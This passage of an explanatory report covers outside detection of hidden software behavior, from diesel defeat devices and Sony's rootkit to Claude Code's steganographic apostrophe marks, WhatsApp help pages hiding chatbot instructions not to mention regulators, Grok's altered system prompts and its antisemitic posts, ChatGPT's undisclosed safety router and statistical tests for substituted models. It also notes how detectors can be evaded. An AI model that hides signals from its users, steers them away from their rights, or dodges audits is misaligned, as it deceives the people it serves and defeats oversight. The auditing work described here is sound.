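The evidence is not quite as clear as in Volkswagen's case. Contag and colleagues read the function sheet's diagram as requiring all of the homologation conditions at once. But according to the explanatory text beside it, any one of four conditions, including the running time, is enough. If the text were right, the timer alone would not end the homologation rules. But the study's main findings agree with tests of the car by Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, which makes the researchers' reading more likely. The researchers also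 had only the seller's word that the firmware image was unmodified.

Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when the study came out. Its denial may have been literally correct, because a timer runs the same way on the road as on rollers and does not detect whether the car is in a laboratory. The car starts every drive in the clean mode and leaves it if the drive is long enough. But the label "homologation" makes an innocent purpose hard to believe.

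CurveDiff is good at finding more copies of a trick that someone has already found by hand. It cannot find the Fiat's device, because it searches for pairs of curves and the Fiat compares one number with a constant. Firmware is full of such comparisons, most of them legitimate. A human reader noticed this one from its location and its name in the function sheet. A monitor could also detect a test from the temperature or air pressure, which are standardized in official tests, or by comparing the car's speed or torque, instead of its distance, with the test's. CurveDiff would miss most of these. It also examines each function separately, so a carmaker could evade it by spreading the check over several functions.

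### Bosch's code and the carmakers' numbers

Bosch built the control units and wrote their software. Carmakers adapted the software to each model by filling in constants, such as the points on the curves or the Fiat's 1,600 seconds. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers had written any of the code. All the code appeared in documents copyrighted by Bosch that named the carmaker as the intended customer. The researchers consider this strong evidence that Bosch created both defeat devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled them.

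The firmware is weaker evidence about who wanted the curves. The words "customer-specific" suggest that Volkswagen asked for the acoustic condition, but the firmware does not record who proposed the curves, who approved them or what Bosch's engineers thought they were for. Investigators need emails and witnesses to establish those facts, and they need the power to compel both.

In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud after a trial of almost four years. Connor (2025) reports in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* that the former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics two years and seven months. A former member of the Volkswagen brand's development board and a former department head received suspended sentences.

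The verdict was not final. According to Automobilwoche, the four saw themselves as scapegoats. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, denies any responsibility. Prosecutors alleged that he knew of the illegal software by May 2014, but the court suspended the case against him because of his health.

The arguments about responsibility continue. In October 2026, an appeal court invalidated a 2021 settlement over the liability of Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports that a fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, opened in Braunschweig that November.

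### Firmware as evidence in court

Domke kept analyzing engine software for another decade. In December 2025, he and Karsten Burger, who works as an expert for courts, gave a talk called *10 years of dieselgate*. According to its abstract, the talk discussed how to document software "that was never meant to be understood by the public" (Domke and Burger, 2025). By then, Domke had examined the software of dozens of control units, and courts "more often than not" considered the suspicious logic he found to be a defeat device. He presumably looked mostly at cars that someone already suspected, so this is not a rate for diesels in general.

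By contrast, an English High Court ruling in July 2026 mostly favored carmakers. About 1.6 million vehicle owners are suing, and the court examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. Volkswagen was not a defendant in this trial. New Law Journal's *Mercedes ‘Dieselgate’ trial given green light* (2026) reports that the court found prohibited devices in three of the 20, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot and Citroën.

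The result depended largely on how the court defined a defeat device. According to the High Court's summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it. It is not enough that the controls work less well on the road. This definition is much narrower than the American regulation, and GM's Cadillac chip, a fix for stalling, might well have been legal under it. The court added that it would have found more defeat devices under a broader definition, including some in cars from every manufacturer at the trial.

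Leigh Day (2026), a law firm representing the owners, described the devices the court did find as "VW-style cycle recognition". Under such a definition, test curves or a block of code labeled "homologation" are valuable evidence because they point to a purpose, which tailpipe measurements cannot show.

But the owners also had to prove that a device made the emission controls less effective, and the court found that "desktop analysis" of the design would usually not be enough without test data. None of the test methods for isolating the effect of one setting on NOx fully convinced the court either. In the Mercedes, the disputed device adjusted a target temperature for the coolant, and the company removed it in an update in December 2015. The judge found that it was a defeat device but that it had not made the emission controls less effective, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly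 Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Mercedes disputes that it was a defeat device. The owners' lawyers objected that the court's definition was much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe, and the owners have asked for permission to appeal.

In 2025 the court also gave the public access to unredacted legal documents listing the values the carmakers used to regulate their emission controls. It found "no proper justification" for keeping them hidden, Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings* reports. Eight years earlier, Contag and colleagues had relied on car tuners for that kind of information.

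## Reading programs on one's own machine: music CDs, trains and a coding assistant

Reading a program by hand is slow, and someone who suspects nothing has no reason to start. A comparison can give them both a reason to suspect the program and a place to start reading. If two things that should match differ, the code responsible is probably near the difference. Outsiders have compared two listings of the same disk, trains that ran with trains that did not, and two versions of an AI coding assistant. In each case, the program ran on a machine that they or their client controlled.

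### Files that Windows did not list

In late October 2005, Mark Russinovich, an independent expert on the inner workings of Windows, scanned one of his own computers to test the latest version of RootkitRevealer, a tool he had helped write. In the strict sense, a rootkit is software that hides files and programs from a computer's diagnostic and security tools. Malware authors usually write such software. Eckhart later applied the word to Carrier IQ.

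RootkitRevealer lists the files on a disk in two ways. It requests a list from Windows, as programs normally do, and it also builds its own list from the raw data on the disk. A rootkit can tamper with the list from Windows, but it can't simply delete its own files from the disk, because the computer has to load them from there the next time it starts. If a file is on the disk but missing from Windows' list, something is probably hiding it.

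Russinovich's scan found a hidden folder, several hidden drivers and a hidden application. He was careful about what he installed, so he would have suspected a bug in his own tool if the file names had not looked suspicious (Russinovich, 2005, *Sony, Rootkits and Digital Rights Management Gone Too Far*).

To find out what was hiding the files, he examined the kernel, the core of Windows. It keeps a table of addresses, one for each service that programs can request, such as listing a folder. These addresses should all be within the kernel, but several pointed to Aries.sys, one of the hidden drivers. Requests for those services therefore went to the driver first, and it could edit the results.

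Russinovich ran Aries.sys through a disassembler and saw that it hid every file, folder and running program whose name began with "$sys$". To check this, he made a copy of the Notepad text editor called "$sys$notepad.exe", and the copy disappeared. The driver hid such files wherever they came from, so it would also have hidden any malware with such a name.

Once the driver was off, Russinovich could inspect the hidden files, and most were labeled as the work of a company called First 4 Internet. He searched the web and found that it supplied copy protection to several record companies, including Sony. He then remembered buying a Sony BMG album, *Get Right with the Man* by the Van Zant brothers, that played only in its own software. When he put the disc in and pressed play, one of the hidden programs became busier, and he confirmed that it was exchanging data with the player.

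The rootkit was meant to hide software that kept listeners from making more than three copies of their music, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006). This software kept running after Russinovich closed the player, and it checked every running program every two seconds. It appeared in Windows' list of services as "Plug and Play Device Manager", which sounds like a part of Windows. Its drivers loaded even in Safe Mode, which people use to repair a damaged system, so a bug in one of them could have made the computer very hard to recover. There was no uninstaller, and when Russinovich deleted the drivers by hand, his CD drive stopped working until he found and removed two more settings.

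A lawyer at EFF told The Christian Science Monitor that the license agreement mentioned copy protection but not a rootkit (*Sony aims at pirates*). Sony and First 4 Internet at first played the matter down, but by mid-November Sony BMG had stopped making the discs and was recalling them. Russinovich later wrote that Sony had "capitulated almost entirely", though without publicly admitting blame.

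The player also contacted Sony's website with an identifier for the CD, to fetch a banner. Russinovich wrote on the same blog that he suspected that if the license had mentioned this contact and the hidden software somewhere deep in its text, the practice would have been just as unethical but legal in most American states.

Others knew about the rootkit before he did. The day after the post appeared, FitzGerald (2005) wrote on a security mailing list that he and others had learned of it about a week earlier but were "honour bound" to keep quiet for a while.

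### Trains that stopped after maintenance

The Polish manufacturer Newag builds the Impuls passenger trains that several of the country's operators use. For years, some of these trains broke down for no apparent reason, often after an independent workshop had serviced them. One of the workshops, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), hired members of the hacker group Dragon Sector to examine the software in the trains' onboard controllers. Newag's own technicians had got locked trains running again. When Woźniak (2024, *Newag admits*) asked how, the company said only that the technicians had restored the "integrity" of the systems.

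Dragon Sector compared controllers from working trains with controllers from trains that would not move. Each controller keeps its program in flash memory, settings that must survive a loss of power in NVRAM, and data it needs only while it is on in RAM. A value in NVRAM was keeping many of the locked trains from moving. The hackers changed it, and those trains ran again.

This showed that the trains were mechanically able to run. It did not rule out an innocent bug, such as a fault counter that nobody had reset after maintenance. To learn what made the controllers lock, the group had to decompile the program, which means turning its machine code back into something like source code. The conditions they reported differed between trains:

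- The train's GPS position was inside one of several areas that covered independent workshops.
- The train had not moved for more than 21 days.
- The calendar had reached a certain date.

The idle time could have an innocent explanation, since an engineer might want a train to be checked after a long standstill. It is much harder to think of a legitimate reason to store the coordinates of competing workshops in a train. Like the "homologation" label in the Fiat's firmware, the coordinates are evidence of the code's purpose.

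The date condition was on train 31WE-015, which locked itself every year from November 21 to December 1 and again from December 21 to January 1. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021. Dragon Sector could not get around the condition by changing a stored value, because it was part of the program. Rewriting the program would have required a new certification before the train could legally run, so they left it as it was. Anyone could test this finding without reading code by checking whether the train stops in late November.

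### Newag's denial and its lawsuit

Newag strongly denies having put locks in the trains. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no such function. He also passed on a "theory" that SPS's hackers had made the trains malfunction by changing software they did not understand.

Poland's Computer Emergency Response Team considered Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy. A director of the operator Koleje Mazowieckie told a parliamentary meeting in February 2024 that his company ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen the problem only on these trains. Newag then weakened the tampering theory by stating in a lawsuit that Dragon Sector's experts had installed no modified software.

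Software copied from a train does not record who wrote it, so a third party could in principle have added the locks. Copyright warnings on the driver's display make this less likely. Newag has written that the trains displayed these warnings while the hackers worked on them. Woźniak writes that, judging by the available information, the warning appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days. The controllers that locked the trains used the same 21-day threshold, although they are a separate system from the display. When Woźniak asked what triggered the warnings, the spokesman replied that Newag did not know because it had not written them.

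Newag is suing SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). It wants almost six million złoty (about 1.4 million euros). At the first hearing, on August 28, 2024, the judge rejected Newag's request to close the trial to the public.

The copyright claim alleges that the hackers copied and decompiled the program without a license. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in *Top System* that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, even if that means switching off a function. Newag argues that this ruling does not apply because Dragon Sector only changed a stored value and therefore repaired nothing. The hackers had avoided a new certification by leaving the program unchanged, but this gave Newag its argument. Woźniak objects that they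 could not have known which value to change without decompiling the program.

Members of parliament questioned Newag at several committee meetings and were not satisfied with its answers. The company says it has told law enforcement more than once about unauthorized changes to its software. It also asked Poland's Internal Security Agency for special surveillance of everyone who had attended Oh My Hack!, the conference where members of Dragon Sector presented their findings. It is unclear how far the lawsuit and the inquiries had progressed by late 2026.

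### A date with four apostrophes

Claude Code is an AI assistant from Anthropic that can read a programmer's files and run commands on their computer. It normally sends its requests to api.anthropic.com, but users can change this address with the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting. According to Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026), Anthropic documents the setting for companies that want to route requests through their own gateway, for instance to control spending. People who buy access to Claude from an unofficial reseller also use this setting.

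In June 2026 a web developer who goes by Thereallo examined an installed copy of Claude Code out of concern for privacy. The program was hiding information in the punctuation of its system prompt, as Thereallo (2026) reported in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Steganography means concealing a message in something that looks ordinary, which in this case was the line that tells the model today's date. Version 2.1.196 composed the line as follows:

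1. If the user had not set another address, or had set api.anthropic.com, the program wrote the ordinary line and did nothing else.
2. Otherwise, it compared the address with a hidden list of domains. An entry also covered everything under it, so the entry "cn" matched every address ending in .cn.
3. It searched the address for any of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu", most of which refer to Chinese AI companies or their services.
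4. It chose one of four apostrophes for the word "Today's", depending on the results of steps 2 and 3.
5. It checked whether the computer's time zone was that of Shanghai or Urumqi, the two for mainland China. If so, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.

The examples in the table come from *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026). Schmalbach reproduced the function and ran it with different settings. The last column gives each apostrophe's number in Unicode, the international standard for encoding characters.

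| Address | Time zone | Date line | Apostrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | Berlin | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | U+0027 |
| proxyai.com | Berlin | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | U+2019 |
| api.deepseek.com | Berlin | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | U+02BC |
| deepseek.cn | Shanghai | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. | U+02B9 |

The line encodes the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the address is on the list, whether it contains a keyword, and whether the computer is set to Chinese time. Four kinds of apostrophe and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits. If all three answers are no, the line takes its ordinary form. A company in Berlin whose gateway had an unremarkable name therefore got no mark, although the program had checked its address.

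A person reading the line on screen will hardly notice the apostrophe, and a text editor or logging tool may convert it to the usual one. Like the yellow dots on a color print, the mark is visible, but detecting it takes the right tool, in this case a program that shows each character's numeric code.

Anthropic also disguised the two lists by combining each character's numeric code with the number 91, using an operation called XOR. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The codes for "c" and "n" are 99 and 110, which XOR with 91 turns into 56 and 53, the codes for "8" and "5", so "cn" becomes "85". The result was then encoded again in Base64, a standard format. Anyone who finds the number 91 in the program can recover the original text by decoding the Base64 and applying XOR with 91 again, but a simple text search for "baidu" or "deepseek" would not find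 them.

Schmalbach decoded 147 domains. Some belong to big Chinese internet companies such as Baidu and Alibaba. Others, such as claude-opus.top and openclaude.me, look like unofficial ways to access Claude.

### Dating the code and confirming it

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 had exposed the marks first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). Thereallo's report, published on June 30, included the reconstructed code, which made the claim easy to check. It also noted that the installed program had Anthropic's digital signature, so the code did not come from malware on one computer.

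Schmalbach compared old versions to find out when the code was added. Version 2.1.90 inserted the date into a fixed sentence. Version 2.1.91 instead called a new function, which read the address setting. Before release, a tool shortens the names in Claude Code's program text to a few meaningless letters, which can change with every version. The new function was called fM4 in 2.1.91, but Ola in Schmalbach's copy of 2.1.196 and Vla in Thereallo's. Comparing the complete text of two versions would therefore turn up many irrelevant differences, so Schmalbach looked only at the place where the program writes the date.

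Security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behavior in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026). The Chinese security firm Antiy also found the code in its own analysis.

Anthropic had released version 2.1.91 on April 2, 2026, and the release notes did not mention the check. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, responded to the reports in a post on X. He called the marks "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorized resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Anthropic has not explained the difference between that month and the April release date. Version 2.1.197, released on July 1, removed the code, but its public list of changes did not mention the removal.

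The stated purpose is believable. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three names are among the 11 keywords.

The purpose may also explain why the information was put in the prompt. A reseller's server, which passes customers' requests on to Anthropic, could easily drop a separate data field labeled "gateway", but it has to forward the prompt to get a useful answer. Only a reseller who knew about the apostrophe would think of replacing it.

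### Spyware, backdoor or neither

Thereallo and Schmalbach showed what Claude Code wrote into its requests, but not what happened to the requests afterwards. Schmalbach did not record any live traffic and pointed out that whether a mark reached Anthropic depended on the router in between. Another company's model may answer a request sent to an address such as api.deepseek.com, and Anthropic might then never receive it. No one outside Anthropic has seen how its servers read the marks or whether the company blocked accounts because of them.

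The code could miss Claude Code users in China and mark users elsewhere, although Ars Technica (2026) described it as a tracker that secretly monitored users in China. A developer in Shanghai who used the default address, for example through a VPN, got no mark from this code, but someone in Berlin who used proxyai.com did. Schmalbach found that the function did not look up the computer's internet address or check for a VPN, though Anthropic may have other ways to tell where its users are.

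Alibaba responded by banning its employees from using Claude Code at work, according to a person familiar with the order cited in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). On July 8 a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without their consent, CBS News reported in *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). The warning covered versions 2.1.91 through 2.1.196, according to The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). That range fits Schmalbach's comparison and the date of the removal.

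The charge about location is partly right, since the date format indicated a Chinese time zone. The charge about identifiers is weaker, because three bits can only sort users into eight groups, not single anyone out. Thereallo's code shows that Claude Code could also place the user's email address in the same block of context, but it did so in a plain sentence unrelated to the marks.

In computer security, a backdoor usually means a hidden way into a system. Penligent found no evidence that the marking code gave anyone remote access, ran commands, or collected files or passwords. Antiy's *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026) fiercely criticizes Anthropic and calls its refusal to serve China discriminatory, but concludes that the evidence does not support the word "spyware" and prefers "backdoor risk". This conclusion is somewhat more credible because a harsher one would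 have suited Antiy's argument.

Anthropic responded to the Chinese warning by saying it had never authorized users in China to use Claude Code, according to Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026). This response does not address users outside China who were marked, or the decision to hide the marks. As of July 7, the company had not published a detailed account of the feature, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026).

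Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious but thought Anthropic should have announced it, for example as a documented data field. A reseller could have removed such a field, but one who knew about the hidden marks could defeat them just as easily by changing the address or the time zone. The marks worked only while they were secret, which lasted three months. During that time, they could also flag a legitimate company whose gateway had a .cn address. Anthropic could have disclosed that it classified custom addresses without publishing the list.

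It is also unclear whether users could have turned the marks off. Claude Code has a documented setting that disables telemetry, but Penligent could not determine whether that setting applied to the marks. None of the functions that Thereallo published checks it.

### When there is nothing to compare

Comparison served a different purpose in each of the three investigations. Russinovich did not suspect Sony BMG until his two lists disagreed. SPS already knew something was wrong with the trains, and the comparison helped Dragon Sector find out where. Thereallo came across the marks in Claude Code by reading the program, and comparing versions then showed how long they had been there.

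Each comparison also needs something the hidden behavior has not altered. A rootkit that falsified the raw disk data as well as Windows' list would have made the two agree. If every Impuls had locked, Dragon Sector would have had no working train to compare against. Schmalbach could date the marks because version 2.1.90 was still available and did not contain them. If Anthropic had built them into the first release, comparing versions would not have revealed them, and someone would have had to notice them in the code or in a prompt.

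Comparing versions of a program also cannot reveal behavior that is not in the program. Shihipar said that Anthropic had introduced stronger protections since the experiment began, but he did not describe them. If these run on the company's servers, no version of Claude Code will contain them.

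## Observing AI services from outside: hidden instructions, switched models and altered answers

When an AI service runs on its vendor's servers, outsiders normally have only black-box access, plus any metadata (technical details that accompany an answer) the service sends. The vendor can replace the model or its system prompt at any time, and outsiders can't examine the earlier version afterward.

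A single strange answer is weak evidence, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. It usually picks each word fragment at random, favoring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely fragment, while higher temperatures produce more varied text. An outsider has to distinguish this ordinary variation from a change that someone made.

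An outsider also can't rely on asking a chatbot for its system prompt. The chatbot may reproduce the real text or make up a plausible one, so the answer needs confirmation from another source.

### Instructions on WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026 outsiders found a system prompt of this kind without having to question the chatbot. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, describes how his company, Redact, found instructions to an AI in the source code of WhatsApp's help pages on October 8. Browsers received this text but did not display it. Redact then read all 545 pages that the help center links to and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. According to Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, the hidden blocks were near an element called "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude" ("LLM" stands for large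 language model).

Most of the blocks were harmless, but two were more troubling. KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) reports that some of the harmless ones explained, for example, that refunds for a paid version of WhatsApp go through the app store.

One note was on the page about deleting an account, which users can do only from their main phone with a working number. The AI was to tell anyone who had lost either that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The note continued: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

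The other instruction applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It required the AI to suggest a legal professional and not to refer to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if the user had raised them. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe states that users can complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them this right.

The text was in pages that WhatsApp itself published, so no chatbot could have invented it. Redact sells software for deleting social media posts, so it had a commercial interest in the story, but others could check its claim. The notes appear in the Internet Archive's October 9 copy of the deletion page but not in its October 18 copy. Journalists examined the archived code themselves, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026).

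WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. It said it wanted the chatbot to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". This explains the note about lawyers better than the one about regulators, since mentioning that a regulator exists is not really legal advice. The fix removed the instructions from the pages, but that does not establish that the chatbot stopped receiving them. Outsiders also cannot tell from the text alone how often the chatbot followed them.

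### Three changes to Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers users on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on employees acting on their own and one on a bad update.

In February, users saw Grok display an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The text could have been made up, but Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that an employee had added the instruction without approval and said that the company had removed it.

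In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. People could tell from the replies that something had changed, without seeing the system prompt. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not quote the instruction. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

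In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update that had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said the instructions came from code that ran before the request reached the model. A published prompt therefore helps only if it is complete and the company is using it, and outsiders cannot check either from the published file.

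In all three cases, the public explanation of who was responsible came from xAI. Outsiders established that Grok's behavior had changed, but they could not tell whether a rogue employee was responsible or the company had approved the change and later regretted it.

### ChatGPT's safety router

The GPT-5 that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in August 2025 was a network of weaker and stronger models, with a router that chose between them (Fortune, 2025). Many users had assumed it was one model. Users complained about losing control, and OpenAI soon brought back the older GPT-4o for some paying customers.

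On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations", such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The switch would happen whichever model the user had selected.

On September 27, a user on X reported that ChatGPT was already redirecting messages, some of them to "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges the next day. Their metadata showed that an "auto-switcher" was on and listed gpt-5-chat-safety as the model that had answered. These records came from OpenAI's own servers, so they are much better evidence than a change in the chatbot's tone. The Decoder reported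 that other users had confirmed the switch and that there appeared to be a second hidden model for messages that might ask for something illegal.

The metadata did not record why a message had triggered the switch. Lex, who called the chatbot "Nexus", compared two requests. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. This suggests that affection or the use of a name could be enough to trigger the switch. But Lex compared only one message of each kind, and they came at different points in a conversation. OpenAI had said its router considers context, so that could also explain the difference. All the exchanges came from one user's conversations with a persona, so they cannot show how often other people's messages were redirected.

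Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28 in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics". The system switched models for individual messages, he said, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Lex argued that this contradicted the September 2 announcement, which Lex took to cover only acute distress. That is not quite right, because the announcement referred to "some sensitive conversations" and gave distress as an example. But it did not mention the safety model, and users only learned that the test had begun when one of them found the model in the metadata. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying subscribers were also angry that they could not turn the router off.

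On October 3, OpenAI began sending these messages to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant instead, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. According to the same notes, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some answers on January 10, 2026, and accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting too. It restored the setting on February 4, after users who chose Extended had received less reasoning for 25 days under the same model name.

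### How to tell two models apart

Without such metadata, an outsider can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the same model. Businesses usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. An endpoint is a particular provider's access point for a particular model. Many companies sell access to the same downloadable models, and a provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one, which means storing its weights with less precision.

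Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Collect several answers to each of about 25 prompts from the trusted copy, and the same number from the API.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets. If *A* is the average similarity between two trusted answers, *B* between two API answers, and *C* between one of each, the distance is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
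4. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times to learn what distances chance alone would produce.

Suppose that, on average, two trusted answers match at 30 positions, two API answers also match at 30, but a trusted answer and an API answer match at only 20. The distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 20 = 20. If both sets came from the same model, a trusted answer and an API answer should also match at about 30 positions, and the distance should be about zero. If only 8 of 1,000 random divisions of the answers gave a distance of 20 or more, a distance that large would arise by chance about 0.8 percent of the time.

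The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4 percent against quantized models and models with a hidden statistical watermark. Complete substitutions were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test always told two apart unless both were from Meta's Llama family, and its power fell to about 75 percent for some Llama pairs.

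In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, in audits that cost at most 93 cents each. They counted an endpoint as faithful if it matched Meta's published weights at either of two common levels of precision, and 11 endpoints did not. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

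That distance does not mean Perplexity had substituted another model, because the test detects that two sets of answers differ but cannot identify the cause. Perplexity's answers varied less than the original's, which could also come from a different setting for randomness. Percy Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this, and the researchers released their code so that others could repeat the test.

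### Resellers of closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run a trusted copy of GPT-5 or Gemini, but auditors can use the official API as a reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it to check "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer such models more cheaply or in countries where the official service is unavailable. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited 24 endpoints from three of them.

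They used a fingerprinting method called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. The table gives LLMmap's best match for each endpoint, with "match" where that model was the advertised one.

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | match |
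| GPT-5-mini | match | match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | match | match | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | match | match | match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | match | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83 percent, failed. In a controlled test where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. With 3 percent of honest cases wrongly flagged, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should fail by mistake. But the controlled test covered only three substitutions. Fingerprinting can also identify only models in its database, so GLM-4-9B may be the closest known match for the model that answered in place of GPT-5.

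In four of the failures, the best match was a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, so not all the failures look like attempts to save money. Zhang and colleagues say a match is evidence of the model's identity but not proof, and that it does not establish the operator's intent.

An endpoint could also pass the fingerprint check and still give abnormal answers. All three endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for the official API. The study could not determine why. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43 percent on a test of graduate-level science, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 45 percent, so a customer who checked only that score would probably not have noticed the substitution. The gap was wider on a mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3 percent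 and GPT-4o-mini scored 14 percent.

A newer fingerprint uses the limits of what a model can recall. *KBF* (2026) tested it on 16 endpoints from eight model families. The fingerprint detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest controls. Sixteen controls are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate, because even a method with a true rate of 17 percent would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them.

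### Honest differences and partial substitution

An honest provider's answers can differ from the reference because the provider chooses a different temperature, adds a default system prompt or penalizes repetition. A test that treats every difference as fraud would wrongly flag such providers. A dishonest provider can also send only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, leaving most answers genuine.

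*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer from the API. The surprise of a word fragment is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. An answer's score is

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

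For example, if the model's own answers to a prompt have an average total surprise of 40, with a standard deviation of 6, an answer with a total of 64 gets a score of 4.

If an honest provider uses a higher temperature, all its answers become somewhat more surprising. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average closest to zero. This removes most of the shift the answers share, but an answer from another model tends to stand out at any temperature. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one honest answer in 740 would score that high. To allow for other settings that providers use, the auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the same procedure on the local model with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

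The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared honest based on their documentation and a short test. With 200 requests, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 percent. To simulate cheating, the researchers replaced about a tenth of the answers with ones from another model. The method detected this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 setups.

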